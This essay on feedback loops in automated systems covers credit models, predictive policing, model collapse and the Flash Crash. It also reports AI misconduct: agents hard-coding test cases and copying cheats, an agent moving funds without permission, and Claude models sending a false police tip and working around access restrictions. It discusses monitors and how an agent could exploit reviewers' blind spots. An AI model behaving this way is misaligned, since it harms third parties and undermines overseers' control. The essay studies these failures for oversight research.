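Let θ be the default rate that the bank predicts, in per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each extra point in the prediction raises the actual rate by ε points. The actual rate is then 10 + εθ. If the bank takes each year's actual rate as its next prediction,

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t).

| Year | Prediction with ε = 0.5 | Prediction with ε = 1.2 |
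|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With ε at 0.5, the prediction settles at 20 per cent, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. This is positive feedback with a gain below 1, which amplifies a disturbance of 10 to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The model is now accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because the bank acted on the prediction, which a check of accuracy alone would not reveal.

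With ε at 1.2, every retraining corrects the previous year's underestimate and causes a larger one. The growth stops only when nearly everybody defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the least curvature that the loss, the model's penalty for errors, can have around the best model. β is the most that a change in the model or the data can alter the slope of the loss. For squared error both γ and β are 2, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1, as in the table. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review with the same main title, points out that the theorem holds even when perfect prediction is impossible.

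Retraining can fail when ε reaches γ/β or when people respond abruptly. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

A stable model can have larger errors than an unstable one. Suppose a prediction that a coin will land heads with probability p makes the actual probability 0.45 + 0.3p. Retraining settles at 64.3 per cent, which is correct. A model that predicts 75 per cent is wrong, since the coin then lands heads 67.5 per cent of the time, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.225 against 0.230). The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer who selected models purely for their accuracy in use could therefore favour those that make people easier to predict. Perdomo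 and colleagues proved that stable models and those with the smallest errors are close together when ε is small.

Later researchers extended the theorem. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its internal parameters. This is more realistic, because borrowers respond to the interest they pay, not to the network's parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

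Old data can help steady a system that changes what it measures, such as a traffic forecast. Suppose a forecast of a 10-minute delay would come true, and each minute added to the forecast keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by 1.2 minutes. A forecast of 9 minutes then attracts drivers and produces a delay of 11.2 minutes. If each new forecast repeats the last delay, the next delays are 8.6 and 11.7 minutes, and the swings keep growing. If each forecast after 11.2 is instead the average of the last two delays, the forecasts are 9.9, 9.4, 10.5 and 10.1 minutes, and the swings die away.

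For the bank with ε at 1.2, the same remedy of averaging the last two years would slow the rise in defaults but not stop it, because both years' errors are in the same direction. The bank would have to weaken the loop itself, for example by limiting how far a prediction can raise the interest rate.

### Records that depend on where the police go

The bank's model changes how many people default. A model can also create a feedback loop without changing the outcome, if it affects which events people record.

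Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, and send patrols there. Officers record the offences they find, and the software uses these records for its next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each colour represents an area, and each ball represents a recorded crime. Every day, somebody draws a ball to decide which area the officer will visit, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

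If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should divide the days equally between them. But the urn settles at a fixed division that depends on chance and on the balls it started with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely. Further patrols cannot correct a bad result, because the officer gathers little evidence about the area that gets few visits.

Suppose instead that the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other. An officer who patrolled in proportion to crime would spend 52 per cent of days in the second area. Ensign and colleagues proved that the second area's share of the urn approaches 100 per cent, because its small lead in recorded crimes brings more visits, which add more records.

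That theorem describes an endless run, and with such similar rates the system approaches the limit extremely slowly. If both areas start with equal records, the second area's records would have to grow to about 100 billion times their starting size before it received ten times as many visits as the first. Forgetting old records speeds this up, because new ones then count for more. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round.

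The simulations used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had prepared for an earlier study of the commercial system PredPol. The table compares the area that had the most recorded incidents with two others.

| Comparison area | Busiest area's share of past records | Its share of estimated drug use | Its share of patrols in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
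| Second-busiest area | 62% | 57% | 100% |
| Area chosen at random | 99% | 61% | 100% |

In the second comparison, the police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 7 in the other, although estimated drug use differed much less. The records were therefore misleading before the feedback loop began.

Counting crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because residents can report a crime without a patrol nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest area about 60 per cent of patrols in the first comparison and 66 per cent in the second. Both figures are still too high, but much closer to 57 and 61 per cent. They also rest on the generous assumption that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes.

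The proposed remedy is to discard some records of discovered crimes before the software receives them. If 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and the rest to area B, the police keep only 10 per cent of the records from A and 90 per cent of those from B. If crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equally to the data (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the extra patrols no longer inflate A's share. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm in this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct rates over 300 simulated years.

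The filter corrects only for where officers go. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one area, the records will remain misleading after filtering, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might then fail. Their evidence also comes from simulations, so it shows how such software can go wrong but does not measure how much it has changed policing in Oakland.

### Language models that learn from model output

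Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and earlier models produce a growing share of it. A developer who collects new training data may therefore collect the last model's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline of models trained repeatedly on synthetic data, and attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

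When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in one text in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand texts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample could not reproduce the fact, and neither could later models trained only on its output.

Errors also build up. Suppose a simple model estimates the average height of adults from 100 measurements that typically vary by 10 cm. Its estimate will typically be off by 1 cm. It then generates 100 heights around that estimate, and the next model learns from those. Each model adds a new sampling error to the error already in its data. The table compares this with an arrangement in which every model learns from all the data so far, including the original measurements.

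| Model | Typical error if it learns only from the last model | Typical error if it learns from all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 2nd | 1.4 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10th | 3.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100th | 10.0 cm | 1.3 cm |

In the second arrangement, the errors keep adding up but shrink fast enough for their total to stay bounded. The tenth batch of heights makes up only a tenth of the tenth model's data, so its sampling error counts for a tenth as much.

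In response to early warnings about model collapse, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers accumulate synthetic data alongside real data instead of replacing the real data. This is a strong answer to the prediction that errors must grow without limit, since developers do not need to discard their old data.

But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can perform worse than one trained on real data alone, even if it doesn't collapse. In the table, the hundredth model has 9,900 synthetic heights and is less accurate than the first model was with 100 real ones. Accumulation also can't supply facts about events that happened after the original data was collected. Adding new real data in each round helps with both problems, and in the height example it would make the error fall towards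 zero.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* does not settle what happens when people filter the output before a model learns from it. A filter that removes errors brings in information from outside the loop. But if the filter has faults, the model will also learn from any output that passed only because of them.

### People who learn from a biased model

People can form part of the loop too. The neuroscientists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, published as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one task, people glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their responses answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

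Training a network to match its data can be enough to exaggerate a bias in that data. If faces gave no clue to how somebody would answer, and 53 per cent of answers were "sad", the network would be right most often by always answering "sad". Real faces carry some information, so the network did not go that far.

New participants who saw the network's answers became more biased. Glickman and Sharot found that people picked up more bias from AI than from other people, and often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them. Training the next network on the new participants' answers would complete the feedback loop. In a different task, accurate AI improved people's judgements, so keeping people away from AI isn't necessarily the remedy. A better safeguard would be to test a model against independent facts rather than against the answers of people who have already used it.

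### The Flash Crash

Loops between automated systems can run much faster than loops that depend on retraining. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that October, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited summary.

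By the regulators' account, a mutual-fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished the sale in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once spent more than five hours selling the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using both people and programs.

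High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold many contracts for long, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began selling those contracts, largely to one another. This increased trading volume, which made the company's program sell faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep what it had already sold. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

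The strength of the volume loop depends on how often traders resell each contract. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, the gain is 0.09m. If other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute and m is 5, total volume settles at about 18,200. This loop alone would make volume grow without limit only if m exceeded 11. However, a second loop operated through the price. As the price fell, potential buyers held back, so each further sale lowered it more.

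By 2:45 p.m., buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices had moved so far. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers and sellers everyone else depended on. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 prices.

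In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-Mini trades account by account and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sell order for 75,000. The crash could therefore have happened without any program malfunctioning. The programs coped with ordinary conditions, but together they could not cope when one seller wanted to sell much more than usual.

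There is some doubt about how much the company's program was to blame. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, while all sellers of its type together sold more than 80,000. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a market-data company's claim that the program never submitted orders for immediate execution, and a later study that found half of its orders were of that kind. Their paper isn't fully independent support for the regulators' account, which was partly based on an early version of the paper.

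The regulators concluded that a pause gives people time to reassess and programs time to reset. In the earlier thermostat examples, delay reduced stability because it made the correction late. Here, though, the pause stopped the fast selling and gave slower buyers time to respond. The recovery fits that explanation, but we can't know what would have happened without the pause.

New rules soon paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. These pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set one off. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, "limit up-limit down", which is designed to prevent trades outside a set price range. The scheme became permanent in April 2019, according to the LULD Operating Committee, which runs it.

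### AI agents that copy one another's cheating

An AI agent can form a feedback loop within a single task because the results of its actions become part of the text it responds to next. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described how this can lead to reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designers did not want. In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement with its Twitter posts reads its earlier posts and makes the new ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In another, an agent doesn't have enough money in an account to pay a bill, so it transfers funds from a different account without permission.

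Pan and colleagues argued that tests with a fixed set of questions miss such behaviour because the agent never encounters the consequences of its answers. The models they tested are now old, but the criticism applies to any agent that works in repeated steps.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied feedback loops between agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code for particular test inputs to pass the faulty test.

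When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. The record was empty in the first round, but 133 of 408 agents cheated anyway. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and didn't read the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

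Cheats then spread through the record. When a cheat passed the tests, the system labelled it "accepted", and teammates who saw it wrote their own. Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record to measure the effect of each extra example.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
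| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The loop therefore depends on the model as well as the record. Vaid warns against treating this result as a fixed ranking of models, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

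Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations: an accepted cheat may suggest that cheating is allowed, and any cheat shows agents how to pass the test. Both probably contribute, because agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". A system that leaves rejected work where other agents can read it may therefore keep spreading the method.

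A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent cheated when it did. More warnings also helped. When agents saw an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

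Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Warnings from the honest agents kept it at 12 per cent.

The planted cheater can't have started all of this cheating, because it had only six neighbours and 11 per cent of the remaining agents is about 21 in each network. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, so seeing others fail can apparently start cheating too. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so how far a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.

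The effect was weaker when a new agent took over. Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated if they had first seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had first seen an empty record. When a new agent started with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. This suggests that much of the influence came from the text of the conversation, as expected for models whose parameters never changed.

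The experiments give good evidence that one accepted cheat can cause others, because Vaid changed the record while keeping the task the same. They give less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary work, because every problem contained a test that honest code could not pass, and most of the agents ran a single model. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to reverse an acceptance. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

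### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act deals with some of these loops directly. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that judge whether people are creditworthy. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

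For the bank, this could mean limiting how strongly predictions affect interest rates, or collecting some data that the model has not influenced. A police force could use Ensign and colleagues' filter if its software fell under the rule. The paragraph prescribes no method and sets no maximum strength for a feedback loop, so "as far as possible" leaves a good deal to judgement.

The original deadline was 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission may also limit the requirement for some Annex I products if the other laws give equivalent protection.

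A system already in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending regulation also lets organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct harmful bias. It mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs but does not require anyone to look for them.

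The wording of the feedback rule fits a credit model that keeps retraining on its own results better than it fits the other loops. The program that sold E-Mini contracts did not learn, and the agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed parameters and only read a shared record. If such agents were part of a high-risk system, a more general sentence in the same paragraph as the rule would still require resilience to errors and faults that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems.

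## Keeping automated systems under human control: what the theory implies

Fifty years before the Flash Crash, Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine could do serious damage before anybody understood enough to stop it. He pointed out that a machine can act faster than people without being more intelligent than they are. People can still criticise what it does, but perhaps only long after the criticism would have helped. Similarly, by the time a driver brakes, the car may already have hit a wall.

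An off switch helps only if people know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with tabes dorsalis, who have healthy muscles but no feedback from their legs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. At 10,000 bottles a day, that delay would leave about 1.8 million surplus bottles. Checking the warehouse weekly would limit the surplus to 70,000.

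Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they must make sure beforehand that the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire". In one of the stories he used as a warning, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might similarly win on points at the cost of national survival.

The need for an exact goal applies to actions that are too fast to interrupt and impossible to undo. A factory that stopped every Friday until its owner had counted the stock could run safely on a less exact goal. People therefore have less to get right in advance when a system acts more slowly or its actions can be undone.

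Wiener's main example of a learning machine was IBM's checkers (draughts) program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the ones its programmer specified or "subsidiary" ones that it derives by following the programmer's rules.

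Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own, but Wiener's bottle factory causes trouble without one, by doing exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's reply is also weak on subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can write the rules for deriving them without knowing what they will be. Samuel lost to his own program, which could hardly have happened if he had foreseen all its moves. The reply fits today's language models even less well, because most of their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

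In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. That was reasonable in 1981, when most computers still passed their results to a person who decided what to do. But Samuel also criticised Wiener for underestimating in 1952 how far computers would develop. That criticism tends to support the 1960 warning, which becomes more serious as machines become faster and more capable.

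### Four conditions for control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which buying a ticket can't reliably win.

To judge whether people have lost control, Chin and colleagues ask whether they can still get what they want, while most writers on AI risk say that people lose control when they can no longer constrain an AI. If a city relied on AI to organise its food deliveries and the software stopped working, the city could lose control of its food supply without any AI gaining control of it.

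Chin and colleagues distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to achieve it. A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes trucks, schedules and drivers. Each driver is also an entity, with goals of their own. The table applies the four conditions to the company.

| Condition | What the company needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and re-setting goals | Delivery targets that it can change when circumstances do | Managers keep a target after a road closure has made it impossible |
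| A working control loop | Ways to sense where parcels are, decide on routes and redirect trucks | Tracking data arrives after a truck has already taken the blocked road |
| Requisite variety | Enough different responses to the problems it will meet | Snow closes three roads and the company has planned only one detour |
| Aligned subsystems | Drivers whose goals at work contribute to the company's | A bonus for speed leads drivers to leave parcels in the rain |

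AI can interfere with each condition. It can lead managers to overestimate what it can do and so set unrealistic goals. It can distort sensing by selecting what people read, and weaken decisions because people lose skills they no longer practise. When people use it to flood courts with fake evidence, judges must handle more disturbances. An AI subsystem can also be out of alignment, as Air Canada's chatbot was when it offered discounts against company policy.

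Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do. A heater powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard won't do so if its settings never let it run at full power. Similarly, a hospital may have the right to switch off an AI service but be unable to exercise that right because it no longer has another way to schedule operations.

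Giving a subsystem more freedom often makes it harder to keep aligned. Drivers who choose their own routes cope better with closed roads, but they can also run private errands. Strict rules have drawbacks too, particularly when work requires judgement, because an employer who dictates every step may not get the result the work was meant to produce.

The theory of autopoiesis suggests a more basic objection. Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that social systems reproduce themselves and that outsiders can perturb them but not control them. Chin and colleagues reply that observing an organisation and changing its incentives counts as control if it reliably leads to the desired result. This seems right, since a farmer can't instruct wheat but can usually get a harvest. Much of the disagreement is about what "control" should mean.

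The paper concludes that people can already lose control through AI that falls far short of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people). The definition is so broad that it partly guarantees this conclusion, since even a chatbot's mistaken discount counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues allow for this by asking who has lost control and at what level, so an airline can lose control of a discount but still control its business.

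The framework also treats speed as a kind of variety, so a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks "temporal variety". But Ashby's counting argument has no term for time, and a regulator with every response it needs can still respond too late, so the analysis should treat delay separately. Conant and Ashby's theorem also does not justify the paper's claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, because "model" in that theorem means only a fixed rule for responding.

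### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was working on an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

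According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

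This case involves two loops. The model acted on the web page, and Anthropic's staff were supposed to correct the model.

| Stage | The model's task | Anthropic's oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | It read a page about a murder, which included a tip form | Staff or monitoring software had to notice the submission among many test runs |
| Decision | It treated sending a tip as a suitable example task | Somebody had to recognise that the form was real and the tip false |
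| Action | It submitted invented information | Anthropic told the police and cut off live internet access for internal evaluations |
| Delay | The tip went out during the test | The police heard about it 81 days later |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Delay matters more when a test runs often. Suppose a company runs 2,000 such tests a day and one in 10,000 sends a harmful form. The company would send about 16 harmful forms in 81 days, but probably none if staff found and fixed the fault within a day.

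The spam filter kept the false tip from detectives long before anyone at Anthropic intervened. It did so without any information about AI models, much as a tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blows. But a filter can't be relied on to stop every false tip, and a more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents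 it had reported earlier in the year.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Cybernetics offers one possible explanation. In Powers's experiments, people moved a handle to cancel whatever pushed their cursor away from its target. If an agent's feedback loop is directed only at finishing a task, a restriction may act as another disturbance to overcome, even though the designer considers it part of the goal.

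That is an interpretation, and the incidents don't show what happened inside the models. It also doesn't fit the police tip well, where the instructions left a gap but nothing was stopping the model from completing its task.

Clearer instructions can fix a gap in the instructions, but an agent that works around restrictions also needs different training or barriers it can't get past. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access prevents the dangerous action while Anthropic checks that its monitoring works.

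### Does requisite variety make human control impossible?

An AI agent can produce far more distinct outputs than a person can give responses. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, its output could carry up to 16,610 bits. A reviewer who can only approve or block that output supplies at most one bit. By a simple reading of Ashby's law, the reviewer could control almost none of what the agent does.

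The argument fails if the reviewer's goal is only to prevent harm, because one response can then deal with many different actions.

| What the agent proposes | If the reviewer approves | If the reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Send an accurate report | The customer gets the report | Nothing happens |
| Delete the customer records | The company loses its data | Nothing happens |
| Pay a false invoice | The company loses money | Nothing happens |
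| Submit an invented police tip | Detectives may waste time | Nothing happens |

The right-hand column could extend to a million kinds of harmful action without needing a third response. Ashby's law allows this because the same acceptable outcome appears many times in one column.

The reviewer still has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, identifying the harmful ones takes at least 0.0114 bits per action on average. That is about 11,400 bits for a million actions, or 2 per cent of what the ten signallers in Ashby's example could carry in a day. But this calculation doesn't include the work needed to reach the answer. A reviewer may have to read thousands of lines of code to learn whether a single change is safe.

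Blocking everything would satisfy the narrow goal of preventing harm, but the company would get no work from the agent. If the company also wants good work, someone or something must distinguish many acceptable results from many unacceptable ones.

People can also restrict the agent's actions. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences of tools, while one with three tools has 243. An agent without internet access can't submit a police tip, however it interprets its instructions.

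Restrictions work only if they are actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so both the model and the people running the tests had false information about what its actions could affect. Counting the actions that a restriction is supposed to allow would not have revealed the mistake.

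People can also use machines to help them supervise other machines. After those incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models did. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the selected transcripts and about 4,000 years to read them all.

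The search found the four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This shows that machine assistance can extend what people can examine. The result is weaker evidence of how many incidents the search would miss, because Anthropic already knew about all four. An earlier search by AI agents had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered them while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found the fourth incident among them.

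Using several automated reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model may well miss the same actions, so a company can't assume their mistakes are independent without testing this.

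Machine assistance can also reduce the delay that worried Wiener. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier only has to decide quickly whether to stop, and the person can take longer to decide what to do next. The classifier must also have the right purpose, as Wiener demanded, but stopping a test is a much simpler purpose than performing arbitrary tasks on the web. Stopping is less safe when other people depend on the system, as traders did in the Flash Crash, when many firms paused at once.

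All these replies are weaker against an agent that looks for gaps. If a reviewer misses 1 per cent of harmful actions at random, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting any given one through. But an agent that could predict the reviewer's mistakes could choose an action from that 1 per cent and succeed every time. This is a serious reason to doubt oversight of very capable AI, but it depends on what the agent knows about the reviewer. The law of requisite variety alone doesn't show that an agent will have this knowledge or that reviewers can't improve.

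### Hazard analysis by control structure

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous gaps in control before an accident happens. Many older methods focus on components that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the whole system becomes unsafe, as may have happened in the Flash Crash.

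The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Look for the causes, such as a missing signal or a controller's false belief about the process.

The third step uses four standard questions. In the table, the control action is a monitor's decision to block a web form.

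| How the control action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | The monitor lets an invented tip go to a real police site |
| The controller takes it when it causes harm | The monitor blocks a genuine report of an emergency |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor blocks the form after the agent has sent it |
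| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | Staff restore web access before the monitor works reliably |

In the fourth step, analysts would ask why the monitor might let the tip through. The monitor may never receive a record of form submissions, or it may wrongly classify the site as a simulation. The configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was of the second type. An analysis could have raised the possibility beforehand, though we can't know whether anybody would have acted on it.

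*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to the scenario in an existing safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, and derived a list of unsafe control actions. The analysis suggested that the method can identify causes that a less structured one might miss. It gives engineers specific faults to look for, so it is more than an analogy. But the analysis was done on paper and didn't measure whether developers who use the method have fewer accidents. The results also depend on the diagram, since analysts are unlikely to find a fault in a connection they forgot to draw.

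### Agent Cybernetics

Leveson's method helps people examine an existing design, while Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose principles for designing AI agents. They call their approach "Agent Cybernetics" and argue that developers have found useful methods mainly by trial and error, without a theory to explain why those methods work. They want agents to work reliably, be able to run for very long periods and improve themselves.

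| Principle | Source in cybernetics | Example of a rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop feedback | Negative feedback | Diagnose a failed software test before editing the code again |
| Requisite variety | Ashby's law | Have tools for the range of situations the task may involve |
| Goal homeostasis | Homeostasis and ultrastability | Reread the original task every 20 to 50 steps |
| Black-box modelling | Learning about a system from its inputs and outputs | Check the state of a computer with read-only commands before changing it |
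| Second-order regulation | Second-order cybernetics | Watch the record of actions for fruitless repetition |
| Context entropy minimisation | Limits on communication channels | Keep a short summary of a failed attempt instead of its whole record |

Their proposal for agents that type commands into a computer bears most directly on human control. The software around the model sorts each command into one of three classes. A command that only reads information can run immediately. One whose effects are recoverable can run if the agent's confidence is above a threshold. A destructive command needs a trial run, much higher confidence and a person's approval.

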